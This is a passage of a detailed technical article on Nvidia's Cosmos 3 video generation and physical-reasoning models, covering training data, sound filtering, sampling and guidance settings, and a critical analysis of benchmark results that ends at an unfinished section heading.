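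One in five training examples was a single image. The rest were videos, with twice as many at 480p as at either 256p or 720p. Low-resolution clips use few tokens, so the network can train on many different scenes, while high-resolution clips teach it fine detail. The 720p group included only clips originally recorded at 720p or higher, because Nvidia never upscaled videos to fill the higher-resolution groups.

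The same clip can serve for several tasks, depending on how many frames the software leaves clean. By the researchers' main account, 56 per cent of examples started from text alone, 16 per cent from a first frame and 8 per cent from five frames, and the other 20 per cent were images. (According to a figure caption, however, the three video tasks were equally common.) *CosmosAlign* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, adapts Nano to forecast traffic video. They changed the proportions for their first round of training because a forecast always starts from earlier footage.

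The software removed the caption from a tenth of the examples, so the network also learned to generate without a prompt. A later step in generation depends on this ability.

Because the reasoner stays frozen, the generator can't recover anything about a prompt that the reasoner fails to represent. Nvidia tested how much the choice of reasoner matters by training two generators from scratch with Nano's design. One used the Cosmos 3 reasoner, and the other used the original Qwen3-VL-8B, from which Nvidia had developed that reasoner. Each trained for 90,000 steps on 256 GPUs, using clips of up to 200 frames at the two lower resolutions. Nvidia compared the generators on PAIBench-G, a benchmark in which a vision-language model answers yes-or-no questions about the content of generated videos.

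For videos generated from text, the content score rose from 73.7 with Qwen to 75.7 with the Cosmos 3 reasoner. Robot scenes gained most, from 66.5 to 71.3. Visual quality stayed at 73.0. When the generators also received a first frame, the content gain shrank to 0.8 points, presumably because the picture already supplies much of what the reasoner would. The researchers list common sense among the gains with a first frame, but their table shows it fell from 89.7 to 89.0.

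This is reasonable evidence that training a reasoner on robots and traffic helps a generator depict them. It is weaker evidence for Nvidia's broader argument for one shared network, because both generators in the test had a capable vision-language model attached. A fair test of that argument would need a third generator with a plain text encoder.

### Mid-training

Mid-training is much shorter, using about 7 per cent of Nano's tokens and 10 per cent of Super's, but it adapts the general video generator to robots and vehicles and introduces two kinds of data that pre-training lacked.

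| Training data | Share of mid-training |
|---|---|
| Images | 10% |
| Video without sound | 32% |
| Video with sound | 8% |
| Actions with video | 25% |
| Video transfer from edges, blur, depth or object outlines | 20% |
| Video transfer from driving maps | 5% |

Actions recorded from robots, vehicles, cameras and human hands make up a quarter of the training mixture, and video transfer makes up another quarter. The older tasks stay in the mixture so that the generator does not forget them. Nvidia multiplies the error on actions by ten because action values are small after scaling, and their errors would otherwise have little effect compared with video errors.

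For transfer, the generator needs pairs of videos, each consisting of a control video and the matching real video. Nvidia selected 3 million good clips from the pre-training data and derived the control videos from them. Simple image filters with randomly varied settings produced the edge maps and blurred versions during training. Two neural networks, Video Depth Anything and SAM 2, estimated the depth maps and object outlines in advance. For driving, Nvidia used a separate collection of 1.1 million seven-camera recordings, which came with maps of the lanes, traffic lights, cars and pedestrians.

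Teaching transfer this way requires no simulator, and the target is always a real recording. But the depth maps contain the estimating network's mistakes, such as soft edges around thin objects. If a developer later supplies an exact depth map from a simulator, that input is cleaner than what the generator trained on. The difference may well do no harm, but training on unreliable depth could also make the generator follow depth maps a little loosely.

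The mix of ordinary videos also changed in mid-training. Of the 74.7 million clips, 46 per cent came from the pre-training pool under stricter quality rules, and 44 per cent showed robots, driving, human activity or first-person footage of hands at work. The remaining 10 per cent focused on things the generator was weak at, such as fast motion and delicate handling of objects. Nvidia also added clips rendered in its own simulators.

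The released Nano and Super models come out of mid-training. For the cup video, a developer could also choose Super-Image2Video, which Nvidia trained further to animate still pictures. This last stage took 10,000 steps and roughly 50 billion tokens, far fewer tokens than the earlier stages. Nvidia used refiltered clips from pre-training, along with about 20,000 synthetic clips and 1,000 hand-picked videos, and trained only for 189-frame video at 480p.

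### Cleaning the sound

Sound from web videos is poor training data for physics because it may be unrelated to what happens on screen. A video of a breaking cup, for example, may include narration and a pop song. A generator trained on such sound could learn a false link between breaking cups and music.

For pre-training, Nvidia used all 138.9 million clips that had a usable soundtrack, because variety mattered more than precision. For mid-training, it cut the set to 18.8 million clips. It kept speech only if a visible speaker was producing it, and removed music unless someone in the picture was playing it.

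*Cosmos 3* describes how video clips are sorted by their sound. A program called SAM-Audio first splits each clip's soundtrack into speech and everything else. Another, SyncNet, checks whether the video contains a face whose lips match the speech. If they match well enough, the clip joins a collection of 6 million speech clips. All others are candidates for a collection of physical and environmental sounds, which ended up with 12.8 million clips.

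The software removes voices from a clip in the second collection if speech or singing takes up at least 5 per cent of the time. If music takes up at least 10 per cent, a vision-language model checks whether a musical instrument is visible, and the software removes the music if there isn't one. For example, it keeps the music when a violinist is playing on screen, but removes a pop song added to footage of a breaking cup. The same rule applies to background music in speech clips. The software then measures each cleaned soundtrack again and rejects it if too much music remains or if it is almost silent. A cleaned speech clip must also still contain speech, while a clip in the second collection must have almost none.

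Nvidia wrote new captions for every soundtrack it had altered, because a caption that still mentioned a voice removed in cleaning would teach the generator to ignore its instructions. For the speech clips, it added a transcript.

### From request to finished clip

The first step is prompt expansion. A language model receives the developer's sentence, "the cup falls and breaks on the floor", along with the photograph, a set of rules and an empty JSON form to fill in. It has to describe the scene first, then what happens at each moment, then the sound. Its description of the first frame must match the photograph, and it must copy the length, frame rate and picture size exactly.

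Either Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic, or the Cosmos 3 reasoner can expand the request. Nvidia trained the reasoner to do this on pairs of vague requests and complete captions. The expanded prompt is plain text, so a developer can read and correct it before generating any video. This check is worthwhile because the language model fills in whatever the request leaves open. It may add a tiled floor or put coffee in the cup, for example, and someone who wants a thousand varied training clips has to make sure that it doesn't add the same details every time.

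The expanded prompt then becomes the reasoner's input, and the generator starts at a noise level of 1 and works down to 0. In its simplest form, one step from noise level $\sigma$ to the next lower level $\sigma'$ is

$$x_{\sigma'} = x_\sigma + (\sigma' - \sigma)\,\hat{v}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the estimated velocity. This is the training equation run in reverse. The photograph's tokens stay as they are throughout.

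In *Cosmos 3*, Nvidia recommends 50 steps and a shift of 10 for Nano and Super. The sample request in its repository uses 35 steps. If the steps are evenly spaced before the shift, the first of the 50 lowers the noise level only from 1 to 0.998, and the last lowers it from 0.17 to 0. About 45 of the 50 steps are above a noise level of 0.5. Most of the computation therefore goes into setting the layout and motion, and little into the final texture. This is too slow for robots, and Nvidia's version for a robot arm uses just four steps.

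### Classifier-free guidance

A velocity estimated from the prompt alone tends to follow the prompt rather weakly. Classifier-free guidance strengthens its influence. At every step, the network makes two estimates, one with the prompt, $v_{+}$, and one without it or with a description of what to avoid, $v_{-}$. The software then exaggerates the difference. Nvidia describes this only as a linear combination, for which the standard formula is

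$$\hat{v} = v_{-} + w\,(v_{+} - v_{-})$$

With a guidance scale *w* of 1, the result is the estimate with the prompt. Nvidia uses a scale of 6 for video. If one number in the estimate is 0.5 with the prompt and 0.4 without, guidance turns it into 0.4 + 6 × 0.1 = 1.0. The network can produce an estimate without a prompt because a tenth of its training examples had no caption.

For Nano and Super, the second estimate uses a negative prompt, which is a full JSON caption of a bad video. It lists waxy skin, flickering shadows, camera shake, and objects that defy gravity or pass through solid surfaces. Steering away from this caption helps suppress the compression noise and other faults that remained in the training clips. But it can't supply physics that the network hasn't learned, because the network can steer away from "objects defy gravity" only to the extent that it has learned what such a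 video looks like.

For Super-Image2Video, Claude Opus 4.7 adapts the negative prompt to each request. The negative prompt for a candle-lit scene, for example, should not list "flickering" as a fault.

Guidance needs two estimates per step, so 50 steps take 100 runs of the generator. Two GPUs can each compute one of the estimates, which almost halves the waiting time. Video transfer needs a third estimate, made without the control video, so that developers can set the influence of the text and the control separately. Nvidia uses a scale of 3 for the text and 1.5 for the control. For predicting the result of a given action, or the action behind a given video, it sets the scale to 1, which turns guidance off.

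When the noise level reaches 0, the second half of the video compressor turns the latent frames back into pictures, and the sound compressor turns the sound tokens into a stereo track.

### How good the sound is

Nvidia built a benchmark, Cosmos-SoundBench, that scores a soundtrack's timing and sound quality separately. A crash can come at the right moment and still sound tinny. The benchmark has 144 prompts for impacts, tools, vehicles, water and similar sounds, and each model generates five clips per prompt.

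Before any clip is viewed, three language models list the sounds that the prompt requires. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, then gives each clip a matching score, with 60 per cent for having the right sounds, 30 per cent for sounds that match the picture in source and timing, and 10 per cent for showing what the prompt asked for. A separate program scores production quality, meaning how clear and rich the recording sounds. The overall score is the average of the two scores.

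| Model | Weights | Matching | Production quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 1.5 Pro (ByteDance) | Closed | 8.21 | 7.06 | 7.64 |
| Veo 3.1 (Google) | Closed | 8.21 | 6.68 | 7.45 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | Open | 8.35 | 6.32 | 7.34 |
| LTX-2.3 Pro (Lightricks) | Closed | 7.93 | 6.70 | 7.32 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | Open | 8.34 | 6.28 | 7.31 |
| Wan 2.6 (Alibaba) | Closed | 7.90 | 6.55 | 7.23 |
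| LTX-2.3 (Lightricks) | Open | 7.80 | 6.39 | 7.10 |
| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | Closed | 7.94 | 5.85 | 6.90 |

Two closed models lead overall because of their production quality. Nano is ahead on matching, but by only 0.14 points over Seedance and Veo, and it trails Seedance by 0.74 points on production quality. Matching would have to make up about 84 per cent of the overall score before Nano overtook Seedance. That weighting would be defensible for a robot that should learn what a dropped cup sounds like, but not for a film.

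Super scores no better than Nano on production quality, so a larger generator does not seem to fix this weakness. Even the smaller open model from Lightricks scores slightly higher. The cause could be something Super and Nano share, such as the frozen sound compressor or the soundtracks from which software had removed voices and music, but Nvidia has not published a test of either.

The timing score gives some evidence of whether a sound coincides with its cause, which the frame-rate experiments did not check. Nvidia also shows a clip in which each hammer blow lines up with a sharp peak in the sound. The benchmark leaves out speech, so the generator's speech remains untested, even though it trained on 6 million speech clips.

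### What Claude contributes to the scores

Before Nano received the benchmark's 144 prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote them as JSON captions that included a description of the sound. It did the same for Nvidia's video benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.7 did it for the image benchmarks. The scores therefore measure Cosmos 3 and Claude together. For the sound test, Nvidia mentions such rewriting only for its own models. Some closed services may expand prompts internally, but a lead of 0.14 points could easily come from better prompts instead of a better generator.

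The rewriting is reasonable because Nvidia's generator expects JSON and would be at a disadvantage without it. A comparison in which the reasoner did the rewriting instead of Claude would have been more useful to developers who want to run everything on their own machines.

The difference between the model alone and the full system is largest for still images. On 28 May, Super-Text2Image ranked first among open-weight models and fourth overall on a public leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, where people vote on pairs of pictures. According to *Cosmos 3*, GPT-5.5 expanded each prompt for that entry, Gemini 3.1 Pro criticised the resulting picture, and GPT-5.5 then rewrote the prompt up to twice. Voters saw only the picture that Gemini had scored highest.

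Nvidia also chose its negative prompts, guidance scales and shifts by testing alternatives on automated benchmarks, including the image and video benchmarks it then reported results on. Tuning settings this way usually inflates the reported scores somewhat. Developers working with different scenes will probably need to repeat the search.

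## How the model reasons about physical scenes

The reasoner reads the prompt when Cosmos 3 generates a video, but it can also work alone and give text answers to questions about pictures and videos. Nvidia trained it for physical reasoning, which means working out where things are, what is happening to them and why, and what a machine could do next. *Cosmos 3* describes several such tasks, each with its own answer format.

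| Task | Form of the answer | Some of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Locate an object in a picture | A point or a box | Labelled photographs and synthetic pictures |
| Locate an object in space | A 3D box with position, size and orientation | 3D scans and multi-camera driving recordings |
| Order events | Start time, end time and description | 743,000 timed events from 55,000 videos |
| Judge whether a video obeys physics | Yes, no or unclear, or a score from 1 to 5 | Human ratings of videos |
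| Plan a gripper's path | A series of points in the picture | Recordings of robot arms at work |
| Explain a driving decision | The decision, the objects that mattered and a short reason | Nvidia's driving logs |

The model gives all these answers as text. It writes a position such as (471, 780) with the same kind of tokens it uses for sentences, so it needs no separate output for boxes or paths.

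Locating an object in space from one picture is harder than drawing a box around it. In a simple camera, an object's width in pixels is

$$w = \frac{f\,W}{Z}$$

where *W* is its real width, *Z* its distance and *f* the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000, a car 1.8 metres wide at a distance of 20 metres covers 90 pixels, and so does a toy car 9 centimetres wide at a distance of one metre. The model has to recognise which one it is looking at and know how large such things usually are. A different lens would change the answer again, so Nvidia adjusted the training data for differences between cameras. It also trained the model to write the finished 3D box directly, without drawing a flat box first.

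### Pre-training on general pictures and text

Nano's reasoner began as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B and Super's as the larger Qwen3-VL-32B. Edge uses one of Nvidia's own language models. Nvidia then trained each reasoner in two stages before it began training the generator.

The first stage, pre-training, used 22.0 million samples, most of which paired a picture or video with an instruction and a correct response. According to *Cosmos 3*, 18.8 million samples had pictures, 2.2 million had only text and 1.0 million had video. Reading text in pictures accounted for 43 per cent of the total, and locating things in pictures for another 16 per cent. Only about 10,000 samples required reasoning about a video. The model therefore learned general skills at this stage, such as reading a label or finding the object that a phrase describes, and most of the physical training came later.

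The training samples differ in length. The answer to a yes-or-no question may take four tokens, while an explanation takes 400. If every token counted equally, the explanation would influence training 100 times as much as the short answer. Nvidia instead divided the weight of each token by the square root of the answer's length, which reduces the ratio to √400 / √4, or 10. The researchers report that this made training more stable and improved benchmark scores.

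### Filtering with an AI judge

Before training, Nvidia removed samples that closely resembled others in both picture and text, which cut the data by 4 per cent. It then used Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, to score each remaining sample from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, completeness and correctness. A response that mentions a spoon when the picture shows none should score low on faithfulness, because training on it would teach Cosmos 3 to invent objects.

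Nvidia kept a sample only if all three of its scores reached the minimum, so it would reject one with scores of 5, 5 and 1 despite the average of 3.7. For pre-training, the minimum was 2, which kept 78 per cent of the data. For the second stage, Nvidia raised the minimum to 5, which only 46 per cent of the pre-training data would have met.

A stricter minimum made the effect of Gemma's judgments more uneven across skills. Samples that teach the model to find an object from a description were lost the most. Those samples may have been worse than the others, but Gemma may also have been a poor judge of them. On a later test of this skill with fixed-camera footage, Gemma scored 45.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 72.4. A judge that often fails to find the described object will reject some correct answers. Nvidia chose the lenient minimum for pre-training partly to preserve such skills, but the fine-tuning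 data did not have the same protection.

### Fine-tuning on robots, roads and buildings

The second stage, supervised fine-tuning, used 2.2 million samples, half of them with video. Nvidia ran 8,200 training steps with 512 samples each, or 4.2 million samples in all, which means many samples were repeated. A fifth of this training used pre-training data, to keep the model from losing its general skills while it learned about robots and traffic.

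Nvidia calculated some of the answers from simulator data instead of having people label them, such as how far a pallet is from a forklift or whether a shelf hides a box. It took a balanced set of 80,000 questions and answers from a synthetic warehouse collection of 873,000. For traffic, it used crashes at junctions from the driving simulator CARLA and varied their appearance with Cosmos Transfer 2.5, one of its earlier video models. This produced 3,400 questions about whether two marked vehicles would collide.

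Human annotators did much of the work on timing by watching first-person videos of household tasks and marking where each action began and ended. The actions lasted only 1.8 seconds on average, so the labels are precise, but a lot can happen between the frames a model samples. Nvidia recommends giving the reasoner four frames a second, so an average action covers about seven frames.

Nvidia trained the model on generated videos to teach it to recognize violations of physical laws, since such videos contain these errors. The training data included 13,500 human judgments of 1,000 generated clips, from the project that became Nvidia's Cosmos-HUE benchmark. It also included 3,400 videos from VideoPhy-2, a research dataset in which people rated videos from 1 to 5 for how well they followed physical laws.

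The fine-tuning data also includes 398,000 conversations about robot-assisted surgery, with questions about instruments, distances and the current stage of an operation. Other data covers crowds, people who slip through a secured door behind someone else, and household tasks in which the model chooses the next action from a list.

### A robot example, from instruction to waypoints

For a simple request, the reasoner may write only a short plan. In an example from the *Cosmos 3* model card, the task is to put a flower into a red bottle, and the plan has four steps: move the arm to the flower, grasp it, move to the bottle and place the flower inside.

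The project website for *Cosmos 3* gives a more detailed example. The model receives an image of a robot's gripper beside an open drawer, along with an instruction to take a block from the drawer and put it on the counter. The prompt also requires the model to name the relevant objects and free spaces, reason about the task, and finish with a path in image coordinates.

The model writes text called a reasoning trace before its answer, and positions in the trace can influence the path that follows. The trace identifies the block, the drawer and the counter, along with a forklift, two vehicles and a small robot that play no part in the task. It then gives positions, with the gripper at (514, 769), the block at (471, 780) and the counter surface at (460, 310). The first number is measured from left to right and the second from top to bottom, so the counter is above the drawer in the picture.

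Next, the trace describes the movement in words: reach the block, grasp it, lift it clear of the drawer, carry it to the counter and put it down. The answer turns this into five waypoints.

| Waypoint | Position | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (514, 769) | Move towards the block |
| 2 | (507, 783) | Grasp the block |
| 3 | (500, 471) | Lift it out of the drawer |
| 4 | (464, 278) | Carry it towards the counter |
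| 5 | (460, 275) | Place it on the counter |

The overall path is sensible, but some of the coordinates conflict. The trace puts the clear area of the counter at (400, 760), which is also the position it gives for the drawer. A robot that followed this sentence would put the block back where it came from. The final waypoint is near the counter surface, so the model did not use the wrong position in the path. A smaller problem is that the grasp waypoint is 36 units to the right of the block's stated position. The gripper might still close on the block, depending on how wide the block appears in the picture.

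The way Nvidia built the training data may explain these mismatches. One vision-language model wrote the descriptions and reasoning, another model located the objects, and the paths came from tracked recordings of real robots or from an existing dataset. A training example could therefore pair a slightly wrong object position with a correct path, and a model trained on many such examples would learn that the two need not match exactly. The trace is still useful for finding mistakes before a robot moves. But a developer can't assume it explains how the model arrived at the path, and software should check the waypoints separately.

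The waypoints also lack most of what a robot needs to carry out the task, including depth, wrist angle and how far to open the gripper. Another program, or the generator acting as a policy, has to supply these.

### Explaining a driving decision

Nvidia wanted the model to connect a car's behaviour to what is happening around it. People wrote explanations for more than 10,000 videos from the company's driving logs, covering the weather, the road, the traffic rules, the important objects and the reason for the car's behaviour. Software then produced explanations for about 1.1 million more videos. The fine-tuning set has 1.08 million video samples from all sources, so Nvidia cannot have used all the driving explanations.

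Suppose that a recorded car is driving along a street at a steady speed when a pedestrian steps out from between two parked vans, and the car brakes. The software looks for the moment when the car's behaviour changes, in this case from cruising to braking, and treats it as the moment of decision. Vision-language models then receive the video, the car's path and speed, and the name of the manoeuvre. From these they produce a structured record, which for this scene might look like this:

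```json
{
  "decision_moment": "0:04",
  "decision": "brake to a stop",
  "critical_components": ["pedestrian entering the lane", "parked vans blocking the view"],
  "reasoning": "The pedestrian is in the car's path, and the vans hid them until now."
}
```

The scene and wording are invented, but the record has the parts that *Cosmos 3* describes. After training on such records, the reasoner can write the decision and explanation itself from a video.

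The labelling models are given the car's action and have to supply a reason for it, and they will usually produce one. If the driver braked for a barely visible traffic light, a model might instead blame a pedestrian on the pavement. The reasoner would then learn a plausible but wrong explanation. The 10,000 human explanations are less prone to this problem, though people watching a recording also have to guess the driver's reasons. In the model card, Nvidia warns that the reasoner can misjudge causes, the order of events and other people's intentions, and that developers should not treat its output as "reliable ground-truth reasoning".

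### Scores on 48 benchmarks

Nvidia tested the reasoner on 48 benchmarks in four groups. The 19 general tests cover documents, diagrams, counting, logic and ordinary video. The 17 robotics tests cover spatial relations, grasping and planning. Nine tests, which Nvidia groups under "smart infrastructure", use footage from fixed cameras in warehouses, streets and public buildings. The other three cover driving. The table shows the average score in each group for Super, Nano and the Qwen models from which Nvidia built them.

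| Group | Tests | Super | Qwen3-VL-32B | Nano | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 19 | 73.7 | 72.8 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 77.5 |
| Robotics | 17 | 57.8 | 52.6 | 55.1 | 48.5 | 58.2 |
| Smart infrastructure | 9 | 62.6 | 56.1 | 61.0 | 52.7 | 58.6 |
| Driving | 3 | 79.3 | 40.7 | 76.0 | 46.4 | 47.2 |

Both Cosmos models beat the Qwen models they started from in every group of tests. Super also beats Gemini 3.1 Pro in smart infrastructure and, by a very wide margin, in driving. It trails Gemini slightly in robotics and by almost four points in the general group. But Nvidia created at least 14 of the 48 tests, including all nine in smart infrastructure and two of the three in driving. A company may have good reasons to write its own tests, since public ones may not cover its customers' needs, but it also knows better than anyone else which categories and answer formats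 to include in its training data.

### The driving lead

The individual driving scores show where the 32-point lead over Gemini comes from. A comparison with Cosmos Reason 2, Nvidia's previous reasoning model, is also useful.

| Driving test | Guessing | Super | Nano | Reason 2, 32B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingoQA (public) | – | 76.8 | 71.4 | 70.0 | 66.4 | 71.2 |
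| Type of collision (Nvidia) | 33.3 | 79.3 | 79.0 | 77.3 | 37.3 | 54.0 |
| Behaviour at stop signs (Nvidia) | 20.0 | 81.6 | 77.5 | 69.4 | 18.4 | 16.3 |

Super leads Gemini by 5.6 points on LingoQA, the only public test, while Nano scores almost the same as Gemini. The rest of the gap comes from Nvidia's own tests.

The stop-sign test has five categories: a full stop, a rolling stop, no stop, an irrelevant sign and a false sign. *Cosmos 3* describes ten videos per category and a score that averages the five accuracies. But the published scores all correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 49, such as 40 for Super and 8 for Gemini, so Nvidia probably pooled 49 videos instead of averaging by category. With so few videos, each is worth about two percentage points, and Super's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 69 to 90 per cent. Its lead over Gemini is too large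 to be chance, but it beat Nano by only two videos.

Gemini and Qwen3-VL-32B score about as well as random guessing. Models that can discuss complicated videos can probably detect, at least roughly, whether a car has stopped. They may have sampled too few frames to tell a rolling stop from a full one, or they may have lacked Nvidia's criteria for separating the categories. Training on Nvidia's driving data would help with either problem.

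The collision test is larger, with 100 videos each of collisions, near collisions and ordinary driving. The smallest Reason 2 model, with 2 billion parameters, scores 74.3 and beats Gemini by 20 points. That model is far weaker than Gemini at almost everything else, so high scores on this test mostly reflect training on similar material. The fine-tuning set for Cosmos 3 contains more than 24,000 dashcam videos of events such as collisions, near collisions and hard braking. The resulting skill is useful to a company that wants to sort dashcam videos into these categories, but it is poor evidence that Super understands traffic better than Gemini in general. Reason 2's scores also show that most of the advantage over Gemini existed before Nvidia combined reasoning and generation in one model.

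### The smart-infrastructure lead

Super leads Gemini by four points in smart infrastructure. Eight of the nine tests come from VANTAGE-Bench, which has 35,027 expert annotations of fixed-camera footage. Super beats Gemini on four of the eight and does worse on the other four. Its largest advantage is 29 points, for drawing a box around an object described in the question. Most of that advantage came from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B, which already beats Gemini by 26 points on the same test. Gemini is clearly better at pointing to objects and at following one object through a video.

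The ninth test, TAR-Bench, covers traffic accidents and other unusual events. At launch, Nvidia promoted Cosmos 3 as the top open vision-language model on this test, but the fine-tuning data included TAR, the benchmark's companion training set. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *From Detection to Understanding*, although most of them work for Nvidia. They report the Cosmos 3 results separately and write that the scores are not evidence of how well the models handle an unfamiliar task.

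In their test, Super scored 48.8 on average, while no model without TAR training reached 40. They also trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an ordinary model a quarter of the size of Super's reasoner, directly on TAR, which raised its score from 30.9 to 53.9, above Super's. Without TAR-Bench, Super's average lead over Gemini in smart infrastructure falls from 4.0 to 2.7 points.

TAR-Bench also shows that the reasoner's understanding is uneven. Zhang and colleagues used ten types of question and 80 clips that were not in the training collection. Super correctly answered 89.8 per cent of the simple yes-or-no questions and 88.8 per cent of the simple multiple-choice ones. On questions about when an incident happened, it scored only 25.6, below Gemini's 32.2. This score is the overlap between the predicted and correct intervals, divided by the total time they cover. If an accident lasts from second 4 to second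 8 and the model answers "6 to 10", the overlap is two seconds out of six, or 33 per cent, which is better than Super's average. A warning system could use such a model to flag a clip, but someone would still have to find the right moment.

Super scored 31.0 for explaining how two events were connected. This score is harder to interpret, because the software compares the wording and meaning of an answer with a single reference answer. "The van hit the cyclist" and "the cyclist hit the van" are very similar by this measure. When reviewers corrected the benchmark's machine-written answers, half of their changes left the text at least 95 per cent the same, yet some of those changes reversed who was responsible.

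Answers also score higher on this measure when they imitate the style of the reference answers. *Reason or Recite* (2026) describes the winning entry on the in-domain leaderboard of a public TAR competition, which combined a model trained to reason with one trained only on answers. The answer-only model did better on the open-ended questions because it had learned how the reference answers were written. Super was also trained on TAR answers and may have benefited in the same way.

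### Robotics and general tests

The robotics results are more convincing. Nvidia wrote three of the 17 tests. On the other 14, Super averages 56.9, compared with 53.2 for Qwen3-VL-32B, the model it started from, and 59.6 for Gemini. Excluding Nvidia's tests widens Gemini's lead over Super from 0.4 to 2.7 points, but Super still leads Qwen3-VL-32B by almost four points. Nano's lead over Qwen3-VL-8B is slightly larger. Some of these gains may reflect familiar material, because the fine-tuning data uses the same research projects as two of the outside tests, RefSpatial and RoboSpatialHome. But the gains appear on many tests by different research groups, which suggests that Nvidia's fine-tuning did improve reasoning about space and objects.

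Nvidia's own benchmarks need to be considered separately, as its surgery test shows. Edge, the smallest Cosmos 3 model, scores 62.1 on that test, while Nano scores 56.1 and Super 44.5. On most other tests, the larger models score higher. A larger model is unlikely to know less about operating theatres, so the scores may depend more on how closely each model reproduces the expected answer formats.

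Fine-tuning brought losses as well as gains in the general group, where Super scores below Qwen3-VL-32B on 10 of the 19 tests, ties on one and leads on eight. Across all 48 benchmarks, it scores lower on 16. It lost 5.6 points on reading documents, 4.5 on counting objects and 4.0 on CausalVQA, which tests cause and effect in video. The document score matters little for a robot, but the drop in causal reasoning is more of a concern because Nvidia designed the fine-tuning to improve this kind of skill. Super scores 77.0 on CausalVQA, compared with 92.0 for Gemini.

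The VideoPhy-2 training data also affects the general average, which includes a test from the same project. On this test, Super scores 47.4, Qwen3-VL-32B 36.8 and Gemini 28.7. Even if none of the test videos were in the training set, Super was trained on thousands of examples of the same rating task. Without this test, its general lead over Qwen falls from 0.9 to 0.4 points. The training probably taught Super something about physical mistakes in video, but the score cannot show how well the model would recognise other kinds of mistakes or follow another rating scale.

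### Tests by other developers

Evaluators outside Nvidia have reported more modest results since the models' release, though most are companies or research teams with products of their own. Kokalj (2026), in *Cosmos 3: Evaluation for Vision Use Cases*, tested Super for Roboflow, a company that sells tools for building computer-vision systems. Super passed 45 of 67 visual tasks, fewer than Qwen 3.5 27B, which is newer and smaller than Super's base model. Super did worst on spatial understanding and counting. Counting is also weak in Nvidia's own results, where both Super and Nano count less accurately than their Qwen base models.

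Kokalj also tried the model on footage from three fixed cameras, without further training. At an airport gate, Super correctly divided the handling of a plane into six stages, from an empty stand through unloading and back to an empty stand. A warehouse with two loading gates needed more preparation. Analysing each gate separately worked better than using the whole picture, and one frame every five seconds worked better than two frames a second. Asking the model whether the load on a pallet was growing or shrinking also worked better than asking it to follow each box.

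The hardest scene was a kitchen where workers assembled tacos. The ingredients were small and similar, and the workers' hands moved quickly. Telling the model where each ingredient was improved its answers, but it still missed some ingredients and got the timing of some steps wrong. These trials were informal, and Roboflow earns money when customers need to train their models further. But the model's weak timing scores on TAR-Bench also show difficulty with fast events.

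Competing models have since overtaken Nano on several spatial tests. *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026), which presents a family of models for robots, compares a 9-billion-parameter version with Nano's reasoner. The RynnBrain model scores 74.9 on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding in video, while Nano scores 54.9 and Super 60.9. On MindCube, which requires a model to combine several views of a scene, the RynnBrain model scores 86.9 and Nano 40.5. Both benchmarks come from outside the RynnBrain project, but some of the paper's other comparisons use the project's own benchmarks and so have the same weakness as Nvidia's.

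SenseNova-SI 1.5, another model in the same table, has the best MindCube score, at 92.1. It scores only 8.6, compared with Nano's 53.1, on RefSpatial, where a model has to find a place or object from a spatial description. A developer who chose a model by its best benchmark could easily end up with one that fails at a closely related task.

*RynnUnify* (2026) reports a comparison more relevant to Nvidia's design, because its model also combines understanding with video generation. The model averages 57.9 on ten spatial and robotics measures, against 53.2 for Nano, and leads on six of them. These results also come from a competitor, but they mean that a combined model can score higher than Nano.

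### Whether the reasoner improves the generator

Nvidia compared two generators that differed only in their reasoner. The one using Nano's reasoner had higher overall content scores than the one using the original Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Scenes | From text: Qwen | From text: Cosmos 3 | With first frame: Qwen | With first frame: Cosmos 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 66.5 | 71.3 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| Driving | 52.6 | 54.9 | 59.8 | 59.4 |
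| People | 74.0 | 76.2 | 78.3 | 79.3 |
| Industry | 77.4 | 78.4 | 84.0 | 84.8 |
| Common sense | 80.5 | 81.2 | 89.7 | 89.0 |
| Physics | 88.7 | 89.2 | 91.4 | 91.6 |

Robot scenes improve clearly in both conditions. Physics scenes hardly change, although Nvidia had trained the reasoner to recognise physical mistakes. Both generators already score around 90 on physics scenes, which left little room for improvement. The reasoner could also be helping by giving the generator a more detailed representation of what a robot prompt describes, such as the arm, the gripper and the object to pick up, which is a simpler explanation than a better grasp of physics.

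Nano's reasoner beats Qwen3-VL-8B by 30 points on the driving tests and by only 7 on the robotics tests. Driving videos did not improve the most, as they should have if these tests measured the understanding that helps a generator. Their scores rose 2.3 points when generated from text and fell 0.4 points when generated with a first frame. Being able to classify a collision or a rolling stop seems to contribute little to generating a video of one, although Nvidia reports only one training run per generator, and differences of less than a point could be chance.

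## How physically accurate the generated videos are

After pre-training, Nano scored 94.6 out of 100 on the physics prompts of PAIBench-G, which Nvidia also used to compare reasoners. Nvidia reports that the released Nano scored only 40.2 on Physics-IQ, which compares generated videos with recordings of real experiments. The scores differ so much because the benchmarks measure different things.

A generated video can look good, with sharp pictures, steady objects and convincing light. It can also be plausible, meaning viewers notice nothing impossible, or match reality, meaning it shows what would actually have happened from the same starting point. A cup falling from a 75-centimetre-high table reaches the floor in 0.39 seconds, or about nine frames at 24 frames a second. If the fall takes 14 frames in a generated video, most people would find it plausible, if perhaps a little slow. But gravity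 in that video has less than half its real strength, and a robot that learned to catch cups from it would close its hand too late.

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) introduced Physics-IQ in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* and found that realistic-looking videos are not necessarily physically accurate. They showed Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated videos and asked it to pick out the generated one. Videos from OpenAI's original Sora were the hardest to detect, with Gemini right only 55.6 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Yet Sora had the lowest Physics-IQ score of the eight model versions tested. Another model, Runway Gen 3, was given a video of someone lowering a burning match into a glass of water and had to continue it. Each frame it generated looked fine, but a candle appeared from nowhere and the match lit it. Eight model versions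 are too few to rule out some link between realism and accuracy.

### How Physics-IQ works

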